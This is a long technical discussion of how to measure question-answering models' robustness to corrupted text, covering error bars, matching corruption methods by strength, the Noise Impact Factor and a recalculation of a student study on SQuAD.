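Training can also affect the result. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets. Models fully trained on SQuAD followed one trend between their SQuAD scores and their scores on the other datasets, whatever their size or design. Language models given only instructions or a few examples were well above that trend. The best model of each kind did about equally well on the other datasets, although the fully trained one was more than 10 points ahead on SQuAD.

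By this measure the models not trained on SQuAD are more robust, but using SQuAD as the baseline favors them. Training on SQuAD teaches a model how long the dataset's answers usually are and how its questions work, which raises the model's clean F1 and therefore its expected score elsewhere. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) shows a similar problem with images, where models trained on two different collections followed different trend lines. Comparisons are safest between systems with the same training data.

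Finally, a system can exceed its expected score and still be worse than before. Taori and colleagues found this with classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. On a test of similar video frames, these classifiers scored on average 6.7 points above expectation, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than without that training. Anyone testing a method for making a system more robust should therefore also report the change in F1 on corrupted input.

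### Sources of uncertainty

Sen and Saffari also added "really", "definitely" or "actually" to each SQuAD question. The model's F1 fell by 6.1 points, compared with 5.1 when they shuffled the sentences of the passage. They tested one random version of each corruption and gave no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the filler words do more harm than shuffling. Tests of language models still often lack error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them.

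A measured drop can vary for two main reasons. Another sample of questions might have been easier or harder to answer after corruption, and another random draw might have hit different words. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the same two sources for language models, where the random draw is the model's choice of words. An extractive system normally gives the same answer whenever it reads the same text, so here the draw is the corruption. If d is the clean F1 of a question minus its corrupted F1, then

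variance of d = variance between questions + average variance between draws on the same question

Satheesh and colleagues repeated their test 25 times with new random corruptions. Repeating a test this way measures how much the result varies between random draws of the corruption, but not how much it would change with other questions.

Working with the differences for individual questions makes the estimate more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one system on clean and corrupted text. (This is Evan Miller, not the John Miller who led the study of new SQuAD questions.) Questions that are hard on clean text are mostly hard on corrupted text too, and subtracting removes this shared difficulty. For n independent questions with an average difference of D, the standard error is

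SE = √( Σ (d_i − D)² / (n − 1) ) / √n

and D ± 1.96 × SE is a 95% confidence interval. Evaluators sometimes use √(F(1 − F)/n) instead, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That formula is for answers that are simply right or wrong, and Miller notes that it usually gives too wide an interval for F1, which allows partial credit.

SQuAD questions are not independent, because several of them share a passage. If a passage is hard to read after corruption, all its questions may suffer. The standard error then becomes

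SE = (1/n) √( Σ_p ( Σ_{i in p} (d_i − D) )² )

The formula adds the deviations within each passage p before squaring them, so the standard error is larger when questions on the same passage tend to deviate in the same direction. On DROP, another reading-comprehension test, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with this method and 0.44 without it. On RACE-H, the figures were 0.51 and 0.46. These are standard errors of scores, and the effect may be smaller for drops in score, since subtracting removes some of what the questions on a passage have in common.

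The SQuAD development set has only 48 articles, and passages from the same article may also resemble one another, so it is worth repeating the calculation by article and reporting the wider interval if the two differ much.

### Calculating the interval

The following procedure works for every summary above, including ratios and floor-corrected losses.

1. Corrupt each question or passage several times with different random seeds. Five draws are a reasonable start.
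2. For each question, record the clean F1, the corrupted F1 for each draw and the average of the corrupted scores.
3. Pick passages at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set. Some will occur twice and others not at all. Keep all the questions of each chosen passage, with all their draws.
4. Calculate the summary on this resampled test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

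Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages, for which the formula is enough, but it saves working out a separate formula for each ratio. The average drop, the slope and the area don't need the bootstrap, because the evaluator can calculate them for each question and then treat the results like d.

Resampling must keep all draws of a question together, because treating five draws on each of 2,000 questions as 10,000 independent results makes the interval far too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to paraphrases by resampling whole questions.

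To find out whether more draws would help, the evaluator can estimate the two variances separately. V_draws is the variance between a question's K draws, calculated with a divisor of K − 1 and averaged over all questions. V_questions is the variance of the question averages minus V_draws / K. Estimating V_draws from the total scores of the K runs is much less reliable. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of the per-question estimate.

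Suppose that a system's F1 falls from 85 to 77 under the following conditions:

- The test set has 2,000 questions on 400 passages, five per passage.
- The standard deviation of F1 over questions is 32 points on clean text and 38 on corrupted text.
- V_questions and V_draws are both 400, so the differences have a standard deviation of about 28 points with one draw.
- The underlying losses of two questions on the same passage have a correlation of 0.1.
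- The evaluator corrupts the questions, with a separate random draw for each.

With m questions per passage and a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

SE = √( ( V_questions × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) + V_draws / K ) / n )

For five draws, this is √((400 × 1.4 + 400/5) / 2,000), or 0.57 points, and the interval is 8 ± 1.1. Other analyses of the same test would give these results:

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
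|---|---|---|
| Clean and corrupted scores as separate samples, one draw | 1.11 | 5.8 to 10.2 |
| Differences per question, passages ignored, one draw | 0.63 | 6.8 to 9.2 |
| Differences grouped by passage, one draw | 0.69 | 6.6 to 9.4 |
| Differences grouped by passage, five draws | 0.57 | 6.9 to 9.1 |
| Differences grouped by passage, 20 draws | 0.54 | 6.9 to 9.1 |
| Five draws and twice as many passages | 0.40 | 7.2 to 8.8 |

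Increasing the number of draws from five to 20 hardly narrows the interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the questions. Doubling the number of passages narrows it much more. Treating the five draws as 10,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.28, half the correct figure.

Corrupting passages rather than questions makes the draws matter more, because one unlucky draw can affect all five questions about a passage. If a draw's effects on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.85 with one draw and 0.61 with five. The simple method for separating the variances no longer works, because it assumes a separate draw for each question. Resampling whole passages still gives a sound interval, as long as each passage has its own draws.

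Some choices affect the whole test set, and resampling cannot measure their effect. The natural typing errors in *NoiseQA* came from three typists, so adding questions would not show how a fourth person types. Tests that use a single computer voice or speech recogniser have the same limitation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied this problem in tests where one language model grades another. He found that the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small because they left out variation from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Intervals that leave out such a source become less trustworthy as the test set grows, because they shrink while the omitted error stays the same. The remedy is to repeat the test with several typists, voices or recognisers, or to limit the claim to the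 ones tested.

### Testing whether two systems differ

To compare how much two systems lose, the evaluator gives both the same corrupted text and subtracts one system's drop in F1 from the other's on each question. The same procedure gives an interval for the average difference. If this interval excludes zero, the systems differ by more than chance would easily explain. Checking whether the systems' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear.

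Small differences need very large test sets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

independent questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the per-question differences between the two drops. This is a simple form of Miller's sample-size formula. Systems A and B lost 8 and 7.5 points, a difference of 0.5. If σ is 30 points, which is plausible when single questions can lose up to 100, confirming that difference would take about 28,000 questions. The whole SQuAD 1.1 development set has 10,570, enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 points, and shared passages probably make it somewhat less sensitive than that.

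With the 1,190 questions of *NoiseQA*, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 points or more. On the naturally mistyped questions, BERT lost 2.8 points and RoBERTa lost 1.1, a difference of 1.7, so the test set is probably too small to show which model loses less to real typing errors. On the synthetic typos, they lost 11.0 and 7.5 points, and that difference of 3.5 is large enough to take seriously.

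## Comparing corruption methods that differ in rate

The claim that deleting words lowers F1 more than adding typos is ambiguous unless the two methods are matched for strength. An evaluator can match them by nominal rate, realised change, harm to human readers or loss of F1, and this choice can reverse the ranking even when the scores are the same.

### Seven corruptions at five levels

The passage corruptions of Saadat and colleagues make a good test case because the paper prints the score for every method, level and model. They took the first 30,000 SQuAD questions, which belong to 6,770 passages, and ran five models on seven corruptions at five levels each. At level L, a sentence of W words receives

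n = int(W × L / 5)

edits, where int means rounding down. A 20-word sentence gets four edits at level 1 and 20 at level 5, while a four-word sentence stays clean at level 1. The same number of edits can mean very different things:

| Method | One edit | A 20-word sentence at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter deletion | Removes a letter from a random word | 20 letters missing, about 13 words damaged |
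| Letter insertion | Adds a random letter or a space to a word | 20 extra characters |
| Typing mistakes | Replaces a letter with its keyboard neighbour or swaps it with the next one | 20 slips |
| Synonyms | Replaces a word, unless it is a name or has no synonym | At most 20 words replaced |
| Word insertion | Adds a random word | 40 words, half of them random |
| Word reordering | Swaps two random words | 20 swaps affecting up to 40 positions, about 17 words out of place |

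Level 5 therefore removes an average of one letter per word, adds as many words as the text already has, or makes swaps that affect up to twice as many positions as there are words. The estimate of 13 damaged words assumes that the program can pick the same word more than once. The altered answers in the paper support this assumption, since some words have lost two or three letters and others none. The seventh method adds grammatical mistakes such as a wrong tense or article, but its formula contains no count, so it is unclear what its levels mean.

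These scores are embedding similarities, not F1, so a wrong answer can earn partial credit, and the paper doesn't report what a completely wrong answer would score. The scores on clean input are also suspiciously high, at 0.999 for DistilBERT, 0.993 for DeBERTa, 0.982 for ELECTRA and 0.954 for RoBERTa. The models had probably seen many of the questions in training. Only 10,570 of SQuAD's public questions are outside the training set, so at least 19,430 of the 30,000 questions come from it. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from models failing to recognise passages they had memorised.

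BERT's clean score was only 0.765, which is odd because DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT. Saadat and colleagues may have used a version of BERT with different training. Its scores on corrupted passages were:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter deletion | 0.683 | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.556 | 0.535 |
| Letter insertion | 0.684 | 0.630 | 0.591 | 0.559 | 0.535 |
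| Typing mistakes | 0.691 | 0.632 | 0.593 | 0.561 | 0.538 |
| Synonyms | 0.729 | 0.698 | 0.670 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 0.731 | 0.710 | 0.694 | 0.680 | 0.668 |
| Word insertion | 0.654 | 0.590 | 0.551 | 0.524 | 0.504 |
| Word reordering | 0.628 | 0.580 | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.551 |

### Equal nominal rate

The simplest way to match two methods is to express their rates in the same unit, such as edits per word, and compare the scores at the same rate. Each column of the table allows this comparison. The comparison assumes that one edit of each kind is equally severe, which is doubtful here. A deleted letter usually leaves a word readable, an inserted word leaves all the original words in place, and a swap moves two words at once.

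Comparing methods at equal nominal rates works better when they edit the same unit in a similar way, as with deleting random words and replacing random words with a placeholder. It doesn't work at all for a method without a rate, such as transcribing a recording.

The numbered levels in image benchmarks are also nominal. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing levels but measures how much each one changes the image. The levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured distortion did not rise steadily with the level.

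### Equal realised change

To match by realised change, the evaluator measures the change in the corrupted texts, for example by word error rate, and compares F1 at settings where that change is equal. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) uses this approach to set severity levels for corrupted images. If a corruption has a counterpart in an older benchmark, as motion blur does, its average structural similarity (SSIM) is matched to the counterpart's at each of the five levels. SSIM compares an image with its original and is 1 if they are identical.

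Matching by realised change assumes that the measure captures whatever makes a corruption strong. For example, letter deletion and reordering can be matched by the share of words altered, counting a word as altered if it has lost a letter or moved. After n deletions or n swaps in a sentence of W words, the expected shares are

deletion: 1 − (1 − 1/W)^n

reordering: (1 − 1/W) × (1 − ((W − 3)/(W − 1))^n)

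In a 20-word sentence, letter deletion at level 2 and reordering at level 1 each alter about 34% of the words. Letter deletion at level 4 and reordering at level 2 each alter about 56%. Reordering needs half as many edits because each swap moves two words.

| Model | Deletion, 34% | Reordering, 34% | Deletion, 56% | Reordering, 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.556 | 0.580 |
| DistilBERT | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
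| ELECTRA | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.738 | 0.787 |
| DeBERTa | 0.886 | 0.855 | 0.815 | 0.801 |
| RoBERTa | 0.811 | 0.776 | 0.701 | 0.682 |

At the same nominal level, from 1 to 3, reordering harmed all five models more than letter deletion did. When both methods altered the same share of words, letter deletion did more harm to BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, while reordering still did more harm to the other two. Matching by character error rate would make letter deletion look even more harmful, because one swap can count as ten or more character edits. Comparing methods by realised change is therefore fair only if the evaluator can justify how it is measured, preferably before seeing the scores.

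### Equal harm to human readers

Two images with the same SSIM can differ greatly in how damaged they look. *RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth in video, therefore targets an SSIM of 0.7 for colour, blur, quality and weather corruptions but 0.2 for noise, so that the corruptions look about equally strong. To check these settings, people were shown a clean frame with three corrupted versions and asked which looked "reasonably" corrupted. They chose the benchmark's setting in 87% of 140 comparisons. This supports the settings for how the images look, but not for how much the damage would hinder someone estimating motion.

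For question answering, the evaluator can match corruption methods by their effect on human performance instead of by how corrupted the text looks. People answer questions corrupted at several rates, and for each method the evaluator finds the rate at which people miss, say, 10% more questions than on clean text. Comparing a system's F1 at those rates shows which methods harm the system more than their effect on people would suggest. This assumes that people are the right standard, which is reasonable when people wrote the text for other people to read.

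It is also expensive and imprecise. With 200 questions per rate, a human failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Mild corruptions cause a further difficulty because people may lose nothing at all. The developers of *Brittlebench*, a test of how language models handle reworded or damaged prompts, checked whether their edits removed anything needed for the answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report that 99.8% of the cases judged kept all crucial information. Even so, the models lost accuracy on six multiple-choice tests:

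| Type of edit | Claude Opus 4.5, points lost | GPT-5, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.38 | 5.66 |

If the methods were matched by how much they harm human performance, nearly all of these edits would count as equally strong, with a strength close to zero. Word-level edits would then clearly look the most harmful to the systems. But each figure is the largest loss in its group, so a group with more variants has more chances of a large loss.

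### The rate at equal loss

The fourth approach fixes the loss and compares the rates that cause it. To find the rate at equal loss, the evaluator chooses a target score F* and finds the two neighbouring rates, r_a and r_b, whose scores F_a and F_b lie on either side of it. Linear interpolation gives

r* = r_a + (r_b − r_a) × (F_a − F*) / (F_a − F_b)

If the chosen loss is 0.15, BERT's target score is 0.615. With reordering, BERT scores 0.628 at level 1 and 0.580 at level 2, so linear interpolation puts 0.615 at level 1 + 0.013/0.048, or 1.27. Each level adds four edits to a 20-word sentence, so this is about five swaps. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other methods and for a loss of 0.22.

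| Method | Edits per 20 words for a loss of 0.15 | Edits per 20 words for a loss of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Word reordering | 5.1 swaps | Not reached |
| Word insertion | 6.4 words | 12.9 words |
| Letter deletion | 8.8 letters | 18.1 letters |
| Letter insertion | 9.5 characters | 18.3 characters |
| Typing mistakes | 9.7 slips | 18.8 slips |
| Synonyms | Not reached | Not reached |

This approach lets each rate stay in its own unit, so a reader can judge whether five swaps or nine missing letters are more likely in practice without treating a swap as equivalent to a missing letter. But it assumes that the chosen F1 loss is the one that matters. Reordering, for example, needed the fewest edits to lower BERT's F1 by 0.15 but never lowered it by 0.22.

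If a corruption method does not cause the target F1 loss even at the highest rate tested, the evaluator should say so and give that rate. Levene and Harris (2026) do this in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, where they look for the amount of noise that doubles a network's error. Their heart-disease network's error never doubled, so they give the highest noise level and the error at that level, which was between 1.37 and 1.94 times the clean error depending on how many inputs they altered.

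Estimated rates are also imprecise where the curve is flat. Between levels 4 and 5, BERT's score on reordered passages fell by only 0.004, so an error of that size in the score could move the estimate by a whole level.

To compare several systems, the corruption rates must be set using one fixed reference system. If they were set separately for each system, every method would lower every system's F1 by the same amount by construction. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) follows this principle. It introduces a new set of image corruptions, with severities chosen so that a baseline model's average error is within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.

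With BERT as the reference and a loss of 0.15, the other models can be tested at BERT's rates, 1.27 for reordering and 2.21 for letter deletion. Interpolating their scores gives these losses:

| Model | Loss from reordering | Loss from letter deletion |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (reference) | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| DistilBERT | 0.119 | 0.120 |
| ELECTRA | 0.147 | 0.157 |
| DeBERTa | 0.153 | 0.115 |
| RoBERTa | 0.203 | 0.155 |

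Compared with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are more sensitive to reordering than to missing letters. DistilBERT has almost the same balance as BERT, perhaps because it is a compressed version of BERT. A system related to the reference system will tend to look equally robust to each corruption method, so the reference should be unlike the systems being compared and should not be one of them. Anyone using the scale also needs the fixed rates and the name of the reference system.

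### Curves that cross or level off

At level 1, reordering was the most harmful of the seven methods for all five models. At level 5, it was still the most harmful for DeBERTa, but word insertion was the most harmful for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and letter deletion was for ELECTRA. BERT's lowest score at level 1 was 0.628, with reordering, and its lowest at level 5 was 0.504, with word insertion. Its reordering and insertion curves cross halfway between levels 2 and 3.

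Summarising each curve in one number hides where the curves cross, and the severity ranking can depend on the formula. For BERT, reordering was more severe than letter deletion by mean relative loss (0.249 versus 0.221) but milder by fitted slope (−0.037 versus −0.045 per level). Among the seven methods, reordering ranks second in severity by mean relative loss and fifth by slope.

The disagreement arises because reordering does most of its damage early. Once a few swaps have separated most words from their neighbours, further swaps mainly rearrange an already disordered sentence. In a sentence of 20 words, the probability that a random swap moves neither word of a given neighbouring pair is (18 × 17)/(20 × 19), or 0.805. After n swaps, the expected share of disturbed pairs is therefore 1 − 0.805^n. The next table compares this share with the models' loss at each level, expressed as a percentage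 of their loss at level 5.

| Level | Neighbouring pairs disturbed | Loss so far, average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 82% | 84% |
| 3 | 93% | 94% |
| 4 | 97% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | 100% |

The two columns are very close, although the calculation uses no information about the models. This suggests that the curves level off because levels 4 and 5 barely corrupt the text more than level 3. The slope still gives these levels full weight. Plotting the scores against the share of disturbed pairs would straighten the curves, though letter deletion would need a different axis.

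Crossing curves also affect comparisons between systems. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested image classifiers on adversarial changes of three sizes. Among four classifiers trained to resist such changes, the one with standard adversarial training had the lowest error at the smallest size, 38%, and the highest at the largest, 92%. It could therefore have ranked best or worst if only one size had been tested. Of 22 recent papers that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 had tested only one size.

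When two curves cross, a report can give the share of the range over which one lies below the other. BERT scored lower with reordering than with letter deletion up to about level 4.06, or 81% of the range. Levene and Harris base an index on this share, but they first rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the loss. Their index ranks a network that predicts cancer deaths as the most robust of five, although the network's error doubles at a noise level of only 0.055. The heart-disease network, whose error never doubles, ranks fourth. The share is more informative when it is calculated from the original curves and reported with the largest gap in each direction.

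### The Noise Impact Factor

Saadat and colleagues tried to account for strength in the score itself. Their Noise Impact Factor divides the model's score at each level by the embedding similarity between the clean and corrupted passages, so that a good answer on a heavily altered passage earns more credit:

NIF = (1/L) Σ (score at level i) / (similarity of the passages at level i)

Here L is the number of levels, and a higher value is supposed to mean greater robustness. The formula is a mean, but the printed values, which run from 4.05 to 6.20, are almost certainly sums over the five levels. BERT's mean score with grammatical mistakes was 0.697 and its printed factor was 4.091. If that factor were a mean, the passages would have a typical similarity of only 0.17 after changes to tenses and articles, whereas a sum would imply a much more plausible 0.85. Dividing the printed values by five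 gives a range of about 0.81 to 1.24.

The same calculation gives a typical passage similarity for every method. Subtracting this similarity from 1 gives the passages' distance from the original. The last column of the table shows a different ratio, BERT's average loss divided by that distance.

| Method | Mean relative loss | Printed NIF | Implied similarity | Loss per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
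| Grammatical mistakes | 0.090 | 4.091 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Synonyms | 0.122 | 4.052 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Typing mistakes | 0.212 | 4.122 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Letter insertion | 0.217 | 4.153 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Letter deletion | 0.221 | 4.148 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Word reordering | 0.249 | 4.210 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Word insertion | 0.263 | 4.091 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The Noise Impact Factor is misleading for comparing corruption methods. It divides the remaining F1 score by the similarity between the original and corrupted passages, so a method that changes the passage a lot can get a high value even when the model does badly. BERT gets its best value for reordering and its worst for synonyms, even though reordering lowered its F1 twice as much as synonyms did. Grammatical mistakes and word insertion have the same factor, 4.091, although word insertion lowered BERT's F1 almost three times as much.

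Dividing the loss by the distance avoids this. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a related ratio for pairs of texts, dividing the distance between a model's internal representations of them near its output by the distance near its input. For BERT, loss per unit of distance varies only from 0.46 to 0.65 across the seven methods, so most of the difference in harm is associated with how far each method moved the passage's vector. For DeBERTa, reordering has the highest ratio, at 0.64, while the other six methods range from 0.35 to 0.53. These ratios are rough because they rely on one similarity for all five levels, and they share the weaknesses of embedding similarity as a measure of change.

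The Noise Impact Factor is less of a problem when comparing systems. Every system receives the same passages, so the similarities don't differ between them, and the factor amounts to an average score with extra weight on the heavily corrupted levels.

### When a ranking is justified

The following steps lead to a ranking, or to a statement of where one holds.

1. Choose a measure of strength and plot both methods' F1 against it, starting from the same clean F1.
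2. Stop at the highest strength that both methods reach. Saadat and colleagues' letter deletion alters at most about 64% of words and their reordering about 85%, so a comparison by share of altered words has to end at 64%.
3. At each strength, calculate an interval for the difference between the two methods' F1, again from per-question differences. Very mild corruptions will usually be tied, because both curves start at the same point.
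4. If one curve lies below the other over the whole shared range, apart from such ties, rank the methods for that system and that measure.
5. If the curves cross, give the range in which each method does more harm.
6. Repeat the comparison with another system and another measure of strength, and report any reversal.

At equal numbers of edits, reordering lowered BERT's scores more than letter deletion did up to about 16 edits per 20 words, and letter deletion lowered them more beyond that. The point where the order switches is uncertain because the scores at level 4 differ by only 0.001. Reordering lowered the scores of DeBERTa and RoBERTa more at all five levels and at both matched shares of altered words, so the ranking for these two models is fairly secure. But it is based on embedding similarity rather than F1, and on questions that the models had probably been trained on.

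Two methods with the same average loss may damage different questions. Tran (2026) describes an edit in *perturber*, IBM's catalogue of text alterations, that swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there". Each tested model's accuracy on a science quiz stayed almost unchanged, yet about fifty answers per model changed, with losses and gains cancelling out. Counting losses and gains separately reveals these changes.

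### Averaging over methods

Evaluators often average a system's loss over all the corruption methods in a test. If several methods are nearly the same, the average gives their shared weakness extra weight. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this for the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C:

1. Train one copy of a classifier on ordinary images, a second copy with added images from corruption A and a third with added images from corruption B.
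2. Measure how much training on A improves robustness to B, as a share of the improvement from training on B itself.
3. Do the same in the other direction, average the two shares and set any negative result to zero.

A score of 1 means the corruptions overlap completely, and 0 means that training on one does not help with the other. The noises, blurs and pixelation, which make up eight of the 15 corruptions, overlapped most. A classifier trained to resist noise had a corruption error 21 points lower than a standard classifier's on those eight, but only 5 points lower on the other seven. Its average over all 15 therefore overstates how well it would classify images with fog or a change in brightness.

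The seven text corruptions have a similar imbalance, since letter deletion, letter insertion and typing mistakes all produce misspellings. Across the five models, mean relative losses from letter deletion correlate at 0.99 with those from typing mistakes, compared with 0.79 for reordering. Five models are too few for a firm estimate, but the three misspelling methods also produce very similar scores at every level. Misspellings make up three-sevenths of a plain average. Combining the three methods into one average, then averaging that with the other four, lowers BERT's mean relative loss from 19.6% to 18.8%. The order of the five models stays the same here, but it might change if their scores were closer.

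Overlap can also save work. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that object detectors' average scores on 15 ordinary image corruptions closely tracked their scores on ten more realistic ones that are expensive to produce. It suggests that later tests of detectors could leave out the expensive set. Someone evaluating text systems could check for a similar relationship before paying for recordings or human typists, as long as the systems in the check resemble those in the later test.

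The average effect of separate corruptions does not predict their combined effect. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-8B fell by up to about 45%, far more than with either edit alone. The order of the edits also affected the result, so anyone who tests a combination should report it.

### Different methods with the same name

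Two studies that report results for "typos" may have made different edits. Half of the typos in Saadat and colleagues' study are neighbouring-key errors and half are swapped letters, while the synthetic typos in *NoiseQA* are all neighbouring-key errors. The *perturber* catalogue, which has 68 alterations in 11 families, includes a general typo function, another that imitates several kinds of human error and a third that asks a language model to add typos. Its closest equivalent to word deletion removes only common words and keeps question words and negations, so it should do less harm than deleting words at random.

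Image tests have the same problem. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that both offer a corruption called "Gaussian Blur" with levels from 1 to 5, and found that the levels in one do not match those in the other. A difference between two published results may therefore come from the programs rather than the systems tested.

Tran proposes to fix this by giving each alteration a defined name and settings. For alterations that do not use a language model, the same text, name, settings and random seed always produce the same output. Two evaluators could then apply an identical corruption, but different corruptions could still vary in strength, and a later version of the program might change the output. Evaluators should therefore publish the corrupted texts along with the program version, settings and seed. Others can then measure how much the texts actually changed, using whatever method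 they prefer, and redo the comparison.

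## A published comparison of jumbled and deleted words, recalculated

In 2023, Haoran Hu, Vijaya Gajanan Buddhavarapu and two fellow students compared two ways of corrupting SQuAD passages, jumbling words and deleting them. They tested BERT-base, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and concluded that RoBERTa gave the best answers but that models like DistilBERT were more robust to noise. The project is small, and the students acknowledge their limited time and computing power. It is useful here because it includes enough scores to recalculate the comparison and has several of the problems described in earlier sections.

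### The scores

RoBERTa had the highest F1 at every level.

| Model | Method | Clean | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jumbling | 86.3 | 86.05 | 83.69 | 82.49 |
| BERT | Deletion | 86.3 | 85.89 | 82.63 | 80.17 |
| RoBERTa | Jumbling | 91.7 | 89.88 | 87.79 | 85.62 |
| RoBERTa | Deletion | 91.7 | 88.63 | 85.55 | 83.24 |
| DistilBERT | Jumbling | 85.7 | 83.00 | 80.82 | 79.09 |
| DistilBERT | Deletion | 85.7 | 82.51 | 80.28 | 78.94 |

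For ALBERT, which Hu and colleagues describe as close to RoBERTa on clean text, the comparison starts at 5% corruption. Its F1 was 86.48, 84.18 and 82.74 with jumbling, and 86.06, 83.02 and 81.21 with deletion.

For the other three models, these are the losses between clean text and the 15% level:

| Model | Jumbling, absolute | Jumbling, relative | Deletion, absolute | Deletion, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
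| BERT | 3.8 | 4.4% | 6.1 | 7.1% |
| RoBERTa | 6.1 | 6.7% | 8.5 | 9.3% |
| DistilBERT | 6.6 | 7.7% | 6.8 | 7.9% |

Deletion harmed all four models more than jumbling did at all three levels. The gap ranged from 0.15 points, for DistilBERT at 15%, to 2.4 points, for RoBERTa at 15%.

### What 15% could mean

Hu and colleagues write that they corrupted 5 to 15% of the dataset and altered only 5% of each passage. Read literally, the rate is a share of passages, and the damage to each corrupted passage is always the same. If the other 85% of passages keep their clean score, the whole 8.5-point loss of RoBERTa at 15% deletion has to come from the corrupted ones, which would have lost

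8.5 / 0.15 ≈ 57 points each.

A 57-point loss from deleting 5% of the words is hard to believe. In a 120-word passage, that is six words, yet the loss is slightly more than BERT-large suffered when Sugawara and colleagues shuffled every word of the passage. The German models of Satheesh and colleagues lost at most 2.5% of their F1 when four words were deleted from a passage, though that test left the answer intact. Damage to the answer cannot explain the difference, because if each word has a 5% chance of being deleted, a system that always finds what remains of a three-word answer loses about 3 points per corrupted passage.

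The literal reading also predicts a straight line. Going from 5% to 15% would only add more passages with the same damage, so the implied loss per corrupted passage should stay constant. For deletion, it comes out as follows:

| Model | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8 | 37 | 41 |
| RoBERTa | 62 | 62 | 57 |
| DistilBERT | 64 | 54 | 45 |

RoBERTa is fairly steady and the other two are not. This difference is weaker evidence than the size of the losses, because a one-point error in an F1 score becomes a 20-point error in the 5% column.

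Another possibility is that the rate is a share of the words in every passage, so that 15% deletion removes about 18 words out of 120. A loss of 6 to 9 points then looks much more natural. But if the deletions could also hit the answer, the losses are, if anything, too small. An answer of n words with k words left can score at most 2k / (k + n) against the original reference. For a system that always finds the right place, deleting 15% of words at random would cost:

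| Words in the answer | F1 points lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 9.0 |

A system that starts from 86 instead of 100 would lose fewer points, roughly 8 to 13, but BERT lost only 6.1. Having several reference answers per question reduces the loss slightly, but a rate per word fits the scores better if Hu and colleagues left the answers uncorrupted or changed the references along with the passages.

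A third explanation concerns the training data, which Hu and colleagues also corrupted. Hugging Face's course chapter *Question answering* gives a standard program for training a system on this task. The program takes the character position stored with each answer, adds the answer's length and marks the words in between as correct. In the Notre Dame passage, "Saint Bernadette Soubirous" starts at character 515 and is 26 characters long. Deleting 5% of the text before it moves the answer about 26 characters to the left. If nobody updates the stored position, the program marks the 26 characters after the answer, roughly "in 1858. At the end of the", and trains the system to return them.

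Hu and colleagues don't say whether they updated the answers' start positions. Outdated positions would harm only training, since the scoring program compares the text of the answers and ignores where they start. But a badly trained system can also fail on intact passages. If it does, dividing the loss by 0.15 makes no sense, and the literal reading becomes possible again.

Wrong training answers can lower F1 by about the amount that needs explaining. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) replaced the correct answer in 20% of SQuAD training examples with a random one from another example, then tested on clean text. F1 fell by 1.8 points for GPT-2, 7.1 for Qwen2 and 6.7 for Llama-2. These are language models that write their answers, and training on a random answer does more harm than training on text just beside the right one, so the figures show only that the explanation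 is possible.

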